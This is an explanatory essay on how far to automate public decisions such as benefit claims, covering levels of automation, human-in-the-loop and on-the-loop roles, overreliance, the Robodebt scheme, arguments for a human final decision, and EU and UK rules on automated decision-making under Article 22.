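# How Far to Automate Public Decisions: Human Override, Overreliance and Stated Uncertainty

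## Stages and levels of automation in a public decision

A public decision is a decision by a public body about a particular person, such as a benefit award, a bail order, a visa or an offer of police protection. Courts, police forces, welfare offices and immigration services use software for these decisions. Some programs give a caseworker a score or draft a letter, and others decide the case before anyone has looked at it. Choosing how far to automate largely means choosing how to divide the work between the machine and the official, meaning the caseworker, judge, police officer or civil servant who decides or reviews the case. Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have argued over such divisions since the 1950s. They developed their vocabulary for aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles, but it also applies reasonably well, though not perfectly, to a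 welfare office.

### The four stages of a claim

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit for people who cannot walk 50 metres without severe pain. The scheme is imaginary, but its rule is of an ordinary type. After she submits the form, the office has several different jobs to do before it replies.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the functions a machine can take over into four classes, and the benefit claim passes through all of them. Information acquisition means gathering the evidence, which here is the hospital records, the doctor's letter and the earnings history. Information analysis turns that evidence into an assessment, such as a summary of 200 pages of records or an estimate of how likely the claimant is to meet the walking test. In decision and action selection,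 the office chooses between an award, a refusal and a medical examination. Action implementation means sending the letter and, if the claim succeeds, making the payment.

The level of automation is how much of a given stage the machine does without a human. It can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system may have a different level at each stage. A recommendation is any machine output that the office gives an official to guide the decision. This includes a risk score, even if nobody in the office thinks of it as advice.

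Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each choice of level first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with the system, and then by other criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. In the claim, some mistakes have much worse consequences than others. If the software requests records from the wrong hospital, the claimant may lose a week. If it wrongly selects a refusal and the office carries it out, she may have no income until an appeal succeeds.

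### Ten levels, and three ways to run the office

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach at the time, so Sheridan and Verplank described intermediate arrangements that would provide some of the benefits. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, their levels were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Earlier engineers had listed what people do better and what machines do better. One such list, reproduced in the same book, includes judgment, inductive reasoning and long-term information storage among people's strengths, though the last is now outdated.

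The original table ran to three pages. The version below follows the short form most later writers use, with the claim office added.

| Level | What the machine does | In the claim office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The official reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists award, refusal and medical examination |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists refusal and medical examination |
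| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The refusal goes out once the official clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out after five days unless the official stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The refusal goes out and a notice appears in the official's queue |
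| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The official learns of the refusal only by looking up the file |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the machine so selects | The official hears only of refusals that the program classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | No official has any part in the claim |

These descriptions best fit the choice of an outcome. For gathering and analysis, "low" and "high" are usually precise enough. Three designs of the same office show how the levels can vary from stage to stage.

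| Stage | Open-file office | Sign-off office | Veto office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | High: software requests all the records | High: software requests the records and shows the official a ten-page selection | High: software requests all the records |
| Analysis | Low: the official reads the whole file | High: software scores the claim | High: software scores the claim |
| Choice | Level 1: the official decides | Level 5: software suggests an outcome, the official approves it or picks another | Level 6: software selects an outcome, the official has five days to stop it |
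| Carrying out | Software sends the letter and payment after the official's decision | Software sends them on approval | Software sends them on the sixth day |

Caseworkers in the first two of these offices have very different jobs, though a minister could truthfully tell the public that a human takes the final decision in both. In the open-file office, the caseworker reads 200 pages and forms a view. In the sign-off office, the caseworker sees ten pages and a score, with a suggested outcome already on the screen.

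### Why the levels do not form one scale

The ten levels imply that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejected this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, though he admits he had repeated it in his own textbook. He treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions. An airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for human control, while playing the piano involves little automation and a great deal of human control. A mousetrap has little of either. A surgical robot has a great deal of both, since its automation lets the surgeon make finer cuts than they could by hand.

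A claim office can also combine extensive automation with substantial human control. The sign-off office, for example, could keep its software but let the caseworker open every source document, correct a fact that the software misread and run the assessment again. The software would do as much as before, but the caseworker would have far more control over the result.

Shneiderman also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX left it out of the user manual, and the pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. People with unlimited control also make deadly mistakes, which is why some railways have systems that prevent drivers from speeding on curves. A welfare office might similarly use a program that blocks any refusal until the file contains a medical report. Shneiderman supports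 the two-dimensional picture with examples but gives no measure of human control, so two inspectors could place the same office at quite different points on it.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, doubt that the levels are in the right order. If whoever fetches the options can filter them, and the chooser has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear which of the two holds the power, even though fetching seems the lesser task. The caseworker in the sign-off office is in this position. If the program leaves the physiotherapist's report out of its ten pages, the caseworker may approve a refusal without ever knowing that the report existed. An honest description of the office would have to include this filtering, which the label "level 5" omits.

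The scale also mixes different kinds of act. Levels 2 to 4 concern the options on the screen, while levels 5 and 6 concern who can start or stop an action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine reports afterwards, and the claimant receives the same refusal under all three. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the title of the 1978 table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A program that calculates the weekly payment from a table of rates needs no human help, but one that handles the claim from form to payment may need it at a dozen points. Calling software "only advisory" or "fully automatic" therefore means little unless the authority says which step it is describing.

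Instead of using levels, Johnson and colleagues would have designers work out what the human and the machine need from each other at each step. The official may need a ranking of the options, the reasons behind it and some indication of confidence. The program may need an approval, or a constraint such as a deadline. They think of this as designing a team. Shneiderman objects to that idea in particular. He thinks computers are not teammates, and that designers build better systems when they think of computers as tools. Both sides want an official who can see what the program did and steer it, so their disagreement matters less for the claim office than it might seem.

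A more damaging charge is that the levels do not help predict how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning made it in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to the engineer David Kaber, who had defended the levels. Kaber conceded that their predictions were inconsistent, but he found them handy and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement, and he hoped that finer-grained models would do better. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that decades of refinement had not produced reliable predictions for complex work, and that the supporting evidence came mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. They also cited practitioners. Several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation and then dropped them, having concluded that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch features on and off separately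 and in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Flight decks and drilling rigs differ greatly from a welfare office, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may give useful predictions for simple work, which includes some claims work. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* also notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended the levels as guidance for designers. The levels remain a convenient way to describe who does what at one step of one decision, but they are an unreliable measure of how much control an official has over a claim.

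### In the loop and on the loop

One boundary in the table, between levels 5 and 6, remains valid despite the criticism. Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the human's role changes in kind there, although the numbering treats the change as one more increment. At level 5 the refusal goes out only if the official approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes out unless the official stops it.

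They use this difference to define two loose expressions exactly. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. They call the first role constitutive and compare it to a gate, and call the second corrective and compare it to a switch. In either role, an override is an official's decision that departs from the machine's recommendation or stops its action.

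The practical consequences appear when an office is short of staff. If half the caseworkers in the sign-off office fall ill, claims pile up and claimants wait. In the veto office, the letters still go out on the sixth day, but fewer people have looked at them.

An official who must sign every decision is in the loop on every claim, even if they review none of them. Whether such a signature satisfies the law depends on legal tests of meaningful human involvement. In the veto office, by contrast, an official who studies a refusal, finds it sound and lets it stand has made no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still see value in her work, because she would have stopped a defective refusal, and they think much of effective oversight consists of watching in this way.

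People on the loop can intervene at different times:

- Synchronous intervention comes before the decision takes effect. The test is whether the official can still change this decision, however much time has passed, so the five-day window counts as synchronous.
- Asynchronous intervention comes afterwards. A supervisor who samples last month's refusals and has the program corrected will help future claimants. The people already refused gain nothing unless the office reopens their claims.
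- Anticipatory intervention sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the software may never refuse a claimant who is terminally ill. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement only if someone can inspect the results and revise the rule while the system is in use. Otherwise it is ordinary design.

A person's role, like the level of automation, depends on the step in question. The caseworker in the sign-off office is in the loop for the outcome of the claim. She is neither in the loop nor on it for the selection of the ten pages, because she cannot see what the program left out. A supervisor who audits the selections might be on the loop for that step, but if there is no such supervisor, nobody is on it.

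Offices often expect one person to fill both roles. The sign-off caseworker has to approve claims to keep work moving, and her managers may also count on her to catch the software's errors. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because someone who takes part in the process may lack the distance to judge it. Where one person must fill both roles, they suggest having a structurally independent person review patterns across many cases, or designing the system to show where the official's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither measure removes the conflict.

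They also distinguish complementary from hybrid arrangements, a difference that affects how much an official's review is worth. In a complementary arrangement, the official could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means, as when a judge weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the judgment depends on how the machine represents the case. The difference is one of degree, and an official can shift gradually from one to the other. A caseworker who has seen a score beside every file for five years may have learned from the scores what a strong claim looks like. Her approval is then a weaker check than the organisation chart suggests, even if she reads every page.

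### Following the machine and overriding it

Where a recommendation comes in the process determines what an official can do with it, and reliance is what the official actually does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure trust and reliance, and it distinguishes between them. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is observable behaviour, namely whether a person adopts the advice. A caseworker may distrust a score but follow it anyway because she has forty more claims to finish by Friday.

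For a single claim there are four possibilities.

| | Official follows | Official overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Machine is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table assumes that each recommendation is right or wrong, which can be hard to establish. In the claim, the right answer is the one the walking rule gives on the true facts, but the office may never learn all of those facts. A risk score needs a cut-off before it can be right or wrong about one person. Where there are more than two possible outcomes, an official can also replace a wrong recommendation with another wrong decision, which should not count as appropriate reliance.

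An official may agree with the machine without having relied on it. Raees and Papangelis describe a finer method for measuring reliance, in which the official records a first view, sees the recommendation, and then decides. Only claims where the first view and the recommendation differ can show whether the machine influenced the official. The method yields two figures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the official's first view was wrong, the machine was right, and the official switched. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the official's first view was right, the machine was wrong, and the official kept that view.

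An invented example shows what the simpler table can hide. Suppose a caseworker decides 200 claims, each ending in an award or a refusal, and the machine's recommendation is right on 160. Her first view matches the recommendation on 140 claims, and she keeps to it; both are right on 120 of these and wrong on 20. On another 40 claims, she is wrong at first and the machine is right, and she switches to its recommendation on 30. On the remaining 20, she is right at first and the machine is wrong, and she keeps her view on 8.

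In the four-way table, she follows 150 of the 160 right recommendations, but she would have reached 120 of those decisions without the machine. Her relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, so she gives way fairly easily to both good and bad advice.

The example also shows why overreliance needs a careful definition. The caseworker followed 32 wrong recommendations. In 20 of these she had already made the same mistake, so it would be odd to blame the machine's influence. In the other 12 she had the right answer and gave it up. Overreliance is usefully defined as following the machine when it is wrong and the official could have known better. The 12 claims clearly meet this definition, but the 20 meet it only if the file contained something that should have changed her mind. The finer method requires an office to collect a first view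 on every claim, which uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine instead of searching for and weighing other evidence, is one possible cause of overreliance. It can lead to two types of error. In an error of commission, the official acts on a wrong recommendation. The program suggests refusing the warehouse worker's claim because her records show wages last month, and the caseworker refuses it, although a letter in the file explains that the money was holiday pay owed from before the injury. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Suppose the program normally flags files with missing medical evidence but misses this one because the hospital filed a scan under the claimant's maiden name. The caseworker sees no flag, assumes the file is complete and does not ask for the scan.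 Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no bad advice.

Not all overreliance comes from bias. If a program is usually right and checking its output takes time that other claimants need, an official may reasonably decide to check only some files, and will then let some errors through. How common and how strong the bias is among officials is an empirical question (see "Do officials follow the machine too readily?").

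The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a disposition to discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when the machine is more accurate than the person. It leads to underreliance. A caseworker who once saw the program make an absurd mistake may override it for months, and claimants it had assessed correctly will then get wrong decisions. Aversion can be hard to tell from good judgment in a log of overrides, though, because officials often have outside information, meaning facts about the case that the machine does not have. A caseworker who has watched a claimant struggle to cross the waiting room may change a recommended refusal to an award for that reason, and the log entry will look the same as one for an override made out of dislike for the software.

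## The case for a human final decision

People who want a human to take every final decision often start from cases where an official has information that the software lacks, such as a caseworker who has watched a claimant struggle across the waiting room. They accept that software may gather records, summarise them and even suggest an outcome, provided that an official decides each case and has the time and power to decide it differently. The choice of an outcome then stays at level 5 or lower, and the official has to consider the case before approving a suggestion.

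Some arguments for a human final decision are about error: a machine may miss a fact, or apply a rule where it makes no sense, and a person would notice. Others are about who is entitled to decide about someone, however good the results are. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. The arguments about error would then lose most of their force, but those about authority would not.

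### Robodebt

Defenders of human decisions often cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Centrelink, the national welfare agency, pays unemployment and student benefits each fortnight, based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the yearly totals that employers reported. From 2015 the government compared these totals with Centrelink's earnings figures on a large scale. Where they did not match and the person did not supply fortnightly details, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

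A simplified example shows how this produced false debts. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Averaging her $26,000 over the whole year gives her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 when she was out of work. The government asks her for $5,850, though she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

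Before the scheme, compliance officers pursued about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to be real overpayments. They questioned the person and could require payroll records from the employer. They sometimes averaged the person's income, but mostly as a last resort. In 2016 an online system took over much of this work, and the government began sending about 20,000 letters a week. The first letters left out the compliance team's telephone number and directed people to a website. Recipients had to find payslips for jobs they had held as far back as 2010. If they didn't, the system could average their income and raise a debt that no officer had examined.

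The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and promised refunds the following year. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the false debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for alleged debts. The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled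 debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

An officer with the payroll records in front of her would have seen most of these mistakes. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence for checking the facts before demanding money. It is weaker evidence for a human final decision, because staff still handled the cases in the scheme's first year, and they also averaged income, applying a bad method that senior people had chosen. For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, but it did not propose that a person decide every case.

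Robodebt also used arithmetic that was plainly worse than the officers' old methods, so it cannot show what would be wrong with a machine that outperformed them. The arguments about authority apply to that kind of machine.

### Individual justice

A rule has to be general, and whoever writes it cannot foresee every case. Suppose the warehouse worker can walk 80 metres after taking a strong painkiller, but the drug makes her too drowsy to go out alone safely. The wording of the 50-metre rule excludes her, though arguably she is someone it was meant to cover. A program trained on past claims will probably group her with other people who can walk 80 metres.

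Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can provide individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Writing about courts, Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, whereas the law has traditionally drawn its authority from a close look at the individual.

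Whether a more accurate program would answer the objection depends on how the office measures accuracy. If it checks each decision against the wording of the rule, the program could score 100% and the warehouse worker would still lose. If it counts the decision against her as a mistake, a better program might learn to catch cases like hers, and the objection becomes one about error. Binns's version applies either way, because he objects to generalising itself. But caseworkers also generalise, especially after five years of handling back injury cases, so the claim has to be that a person can set the comparison aside, even if many do not. Binns also sees a risk that only some people will receive human judgment, which would make individual justice unequal.

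### Dignity and being heard

Courts let defendants speak before sentencing even when nobody expects it to change the sentence. Many people think being heard matters for its own sake. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the most thorough critique of this view, Huq (2020) sets out several versions of it before rejecting them. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance denies their self-worth. Another scholar, T.R.S. Allan, sees participation as part of what gives the law a moral claim on a citizen's allegiance.

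Even a correct refusal would still wrong the claimant if nobody was willing to discuss it. But it is less clear that this argument requires a human to make every decision. It does require that the person who hears the claimant can change the result, since the hearing would otherwise be meaningless. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. An office could respect such a right by letting the machine decide first and having an official hear the challenges.

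That arrangement helps only people who know they have something to challenge. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that a person may never learn that AI influenced the decision, and that she may learn little about her own case from a general account of the system. Some Robodebt recipients paid because they assumed the government must be right. A human who decides every claim gives at least some attention to people who would never appeal.

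The argument also has a practical version. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues found that people who feel fairly treated by officials are more willing to defer to them, though Huq notes that later researchers have questioned the evidence. This version does depend on results, so it would no longer be a reason to prefer a human if claimants came to feel just as well heard by a machine.

### Discretion at the front line

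In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases, too little time and vague or conflicting goals, and the routines they invent to cope become the policy that the public experiences. He thought discretion was hard to remove from this work because the situations are too complicated for a programmed response and because people want officials to respond to them as people.

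Bernardo Zacka spent eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the United States, and drew on the experience in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He describes front-line workers as moral agents who must balance efficiency, fairness, respect and responsiveness to individual need. A manual cannot settle every conflict between these aims. For example, a caseworker who spends an extra half-hour with a confused claimant responds to that person's need but makes everyone else in the queue wait.

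Some of these decisions have no agreed right answer, so it makes little sense to ask whether the machine is more accurate. The argument for a human here is about authority. If someone has to choose between public values in a particular case, it should be a person the public has appointed to do so. Another argument is that the caseworker has information the machine lacks, such as what they saw in the waiting room. This argument would weaken if the machine obtained the same facts or did well enough without them.

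Lipsky and Zacka both have reservations about front-line officials. Lipsky describes workers who ration their effort and favour clients likely to succeed. Zacka warns of officials who become indifferent, who see their work mainly as catching cheats, or who become so devoted to some clients that they neglect others. Defenders of discretion therefore need to explain how an office would prevent these failings, and why that would be easier than improving the software.

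### Responsibility that leads back to a person

If a public body wrongly cuts off someone's income, somebody ought to answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written largely with weapons in mind, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for this. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

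Robodebt's averaging fairly clearly failed the tracking condition. The reason for reducing a benefit is that the person earned money in that fortnight, but the calculation did not depend on whether she did.

A decision signed by a human can also fail the tracing condition. Nevada planned to use software that reads the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and recommends a ruling, which a human referee then signs or revises. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW. In five minutes, the referee can hardly have formed the reasons given in the ruling she signs. If she disagrees with the software, the department investigates the discrepancy, so disagreeing makes work for other people.

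This argument would still hold if machines became more accurate, because even a very good machine will sometimes be wrong. But it supports a human final decision less directly than its defenders might hope. Tracing an error to the person responsible may lead to a designer or a minister, and for Robodebt those were the right people to ask. Putting a caseworker in the loop may even obscure their responsibility (see "The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision").

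### Huq's objection, and the replies

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks what a "human decision" could mean. People choose a program's goal, select its data and label the examples, so human judgment is already part of its output. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. Huq asks why that timing should matter so much. He thinks machines often make fewer mistakes (see "The case for giving each decision to whoever errs less"), but much of his argument does not depend on that claim.

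He thinks the defenders assume what they need to prove about dignity. In a crowded welfare office, a powerful stranger may air your flaws and perhaps dislike you, while a machine would show no contempt. He also suspects that the wish for a human may be a habit, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. To people who want a human because they hope for mercy, he replies that mercy is discretionary and nobody has a right to it.

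His hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this is troubling but denies that it supports a general right:

- People with money, education or confidence are likelier to appeal than people with good cases. Some will have been rightly refused, and a human reviewer cannot always tell them from the Taylors.
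- Where the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, new facts that the person wants to raise may not count.
- If the program ignores something important, the proper remedy is to repair it for everyone. Correcting one case at a time may delay that repair.

He is more sympathetic to the demand to be judged as an individual. He says a machine can use evidence about a particular person, and that officials often rely on statistics too. He sees nothing wrong with using evidence about groups to make a prediction, as in a bail decision, but he thinks the difference between group and individual evidence matters when blaming someone for a past act. Punishment deters only if it depends on what the person did, and a conclusion drawn from group statistics would be the same whether or not the person committed the act. But most government programs involve prediction, and in any case he thinks deterrence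 is the state's interest, not the individual's.

Huq proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. He uses "well-calibrated" loosely, to describe a program that does not rest on flawed data and meets common industry standards, and he leaves most of the details for later work. "Calibration" usually refers more narrowly to how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right.

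Some of his critics reject the comparison with fallible officials. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people who point to human failings overlook the complexity of both human and machine decisions, and that decisions about people require special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban would keep oversight of whole systems and add an individual right alongside it. That seems the better answer to the Taylor case, because a repaired program would help later applicants, but Taylor needed a home at once. Complaints like hers are one way an agency learns that a program needs repair. The point about mercy is also weaker than it looks, since a person might have a right to a decision-maker who can show mercy even though nobody has a right to receive it.

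Huq himself makes two concessions. In a footnote he admits that he has no full answer to Allan's claim that a legitimate state must let people take part in decisions about them, though he does not find it compelling. He also thinks machines are unfit for decisions with an ethical element, and expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. He based that limit on what the technology could do, and he was writing in 2020 with predictive tools in mind. Software like Nevada's now drafts whole rulings. If programs become able to weigh ethical reasons competently, Huq will have to let them decide such cases or adopt the kind of principled objection he rejected.

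Rights have not always rested on a single philosophical foundation. Shany (2023) examined how people have justified new human rights and identified moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision might gain political support without satisfying Huq. It might also lose that support. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq, raises the possibility that the public will one day demand decisions by AI.

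### Who holds the position now

Support for human decisions is still easy to find among people who work in public services. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people in and around British public services, conducted between June and August 2025 with a focus on provision for children with special educational needs and disabilities. One participant opposed using AI "at the moment" for decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. Another never wanted AI to take over decisions "where humans should be involved". Only the first objection could fade as the systems improve. The sample is too small to show how common either view is.

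The second participant also described a near miss in which a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and the summary contained something completely different. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan. Others worried that support plans would all start to look the same and omit a child's particular needs, although the law requires individual provision. But one interviewee thought AI could make decisions fairer, because an authority can monitor a tool for bias but cannot see what an official is thinking.

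The Catholic Church has taken up the position in more absolute terms. In August 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a conference of public administration specialists that entrusting decisions about human life to machines was a serious problem, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI*. On 30 October, he warned scientists and other experts at the Vatican that a person entered in a border-control database may be reduced to a piece of data (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He also opposed legal personhood for AI because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

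The two parts of his central demand do not quite match. He said that "certain decisions must never be delegated", but then asked that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Giving a border officer five days to stop an automatic refusal might meet the second demand but would not meet the first, because the machine would already have made the decision.

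## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Lawmakers face the same choice between reserving a decision for a human and having a human oversee it, but they must define it in terms a court can apply. They usually require "meaningful human involvement", which means that a person must take a real part in the decision and not just sign it. Other tests are whether the official gathered enough facts and whether the software lets anyone stop it.

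### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has legal effects. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

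The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A welfare office will normally need the third exception, because it has no contract with the claimant and she can hardly give free consent when her income depends on it. If the decision uses health data, as in the warehouse worker's case, the office needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

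Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finished in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. This rules out a literal reading of "solely", which would let an office escape the article by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. However, the guidelines set no minimum time per case and no override rate below which a review looks suspect. Article 22 also stops applying once a person is genuinely involved, even if the software is poor and the person is careless.

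### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice considered how the law applies when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but withheld the weights used to calculate it as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision because the bank had refused the loan.

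The Court disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bad score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and on SCHUFA's argument the agency would not have to.

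The ruling matters to any public body that buys risk scores, and it can also affect those that produce their own. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a program that the state employment service had designed to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The court sent the case back for findings on how far the advisers' decisions would depend on the program's result. "Draws strongly" describes a pattern of behaviour, and the EU Court gave no figure for it. If a caseworker studies one claim carefully in an office that otherwise follows the score 99% of the time, it is unclear whether the caseworker's care or the office's usual practice should count for that claimant.

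People subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

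A benefit office could do the same by telling the warehouse worker that the recommendation would have been different if her records had listed her walking distance as 45 metres instead of 80. She could then check whether the 80 was right. The ruling concerns the explanation the claimant receives. The section "Do explanations show an official when to override?" covers whether explanations also help the official.

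Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem to have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, said that a compromise text circulated among member states early in 2026 appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that member states settled their negotiating position in October and were then due to enter talks with the Parliament and the Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

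### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions where they use sensitive data. Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes significant decisions this way must tell people about them, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so they could change the standard without a new Act.

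The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. Her criticism applies most strongly to decisions that use no sensitive data, such as a penalty for a late form. The warehouse worker's claim depends on health data, so the office still needs either her explicit consent or both legal authority and a recognised reason of substantial public interest. The Social Security Act 1998 already provides some legal authority by allowing a computer to make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf.

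The ICO set out what it expects of a reviewer in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
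- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO wants reviewers to apply it every time they decide about a person, so it rejects ad hoc spot checks. If a supervisor reads one refusal in 20, the other 19 claimants have had no human involvement in their decisions. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because it happens before anyone knows about the particular claimant. Typing in the data is not enough if the decision is then automated. The ICO also wants a record of how the human was involved.

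The veto office struggles to meet these criteria, because a refusal goes out after five days unless someone stops it. An official who opens a refusal on the third day, studies it and lets it stand has probably met them, since she could still have changed it. Refusals that nobody opens are solely automated decisions.

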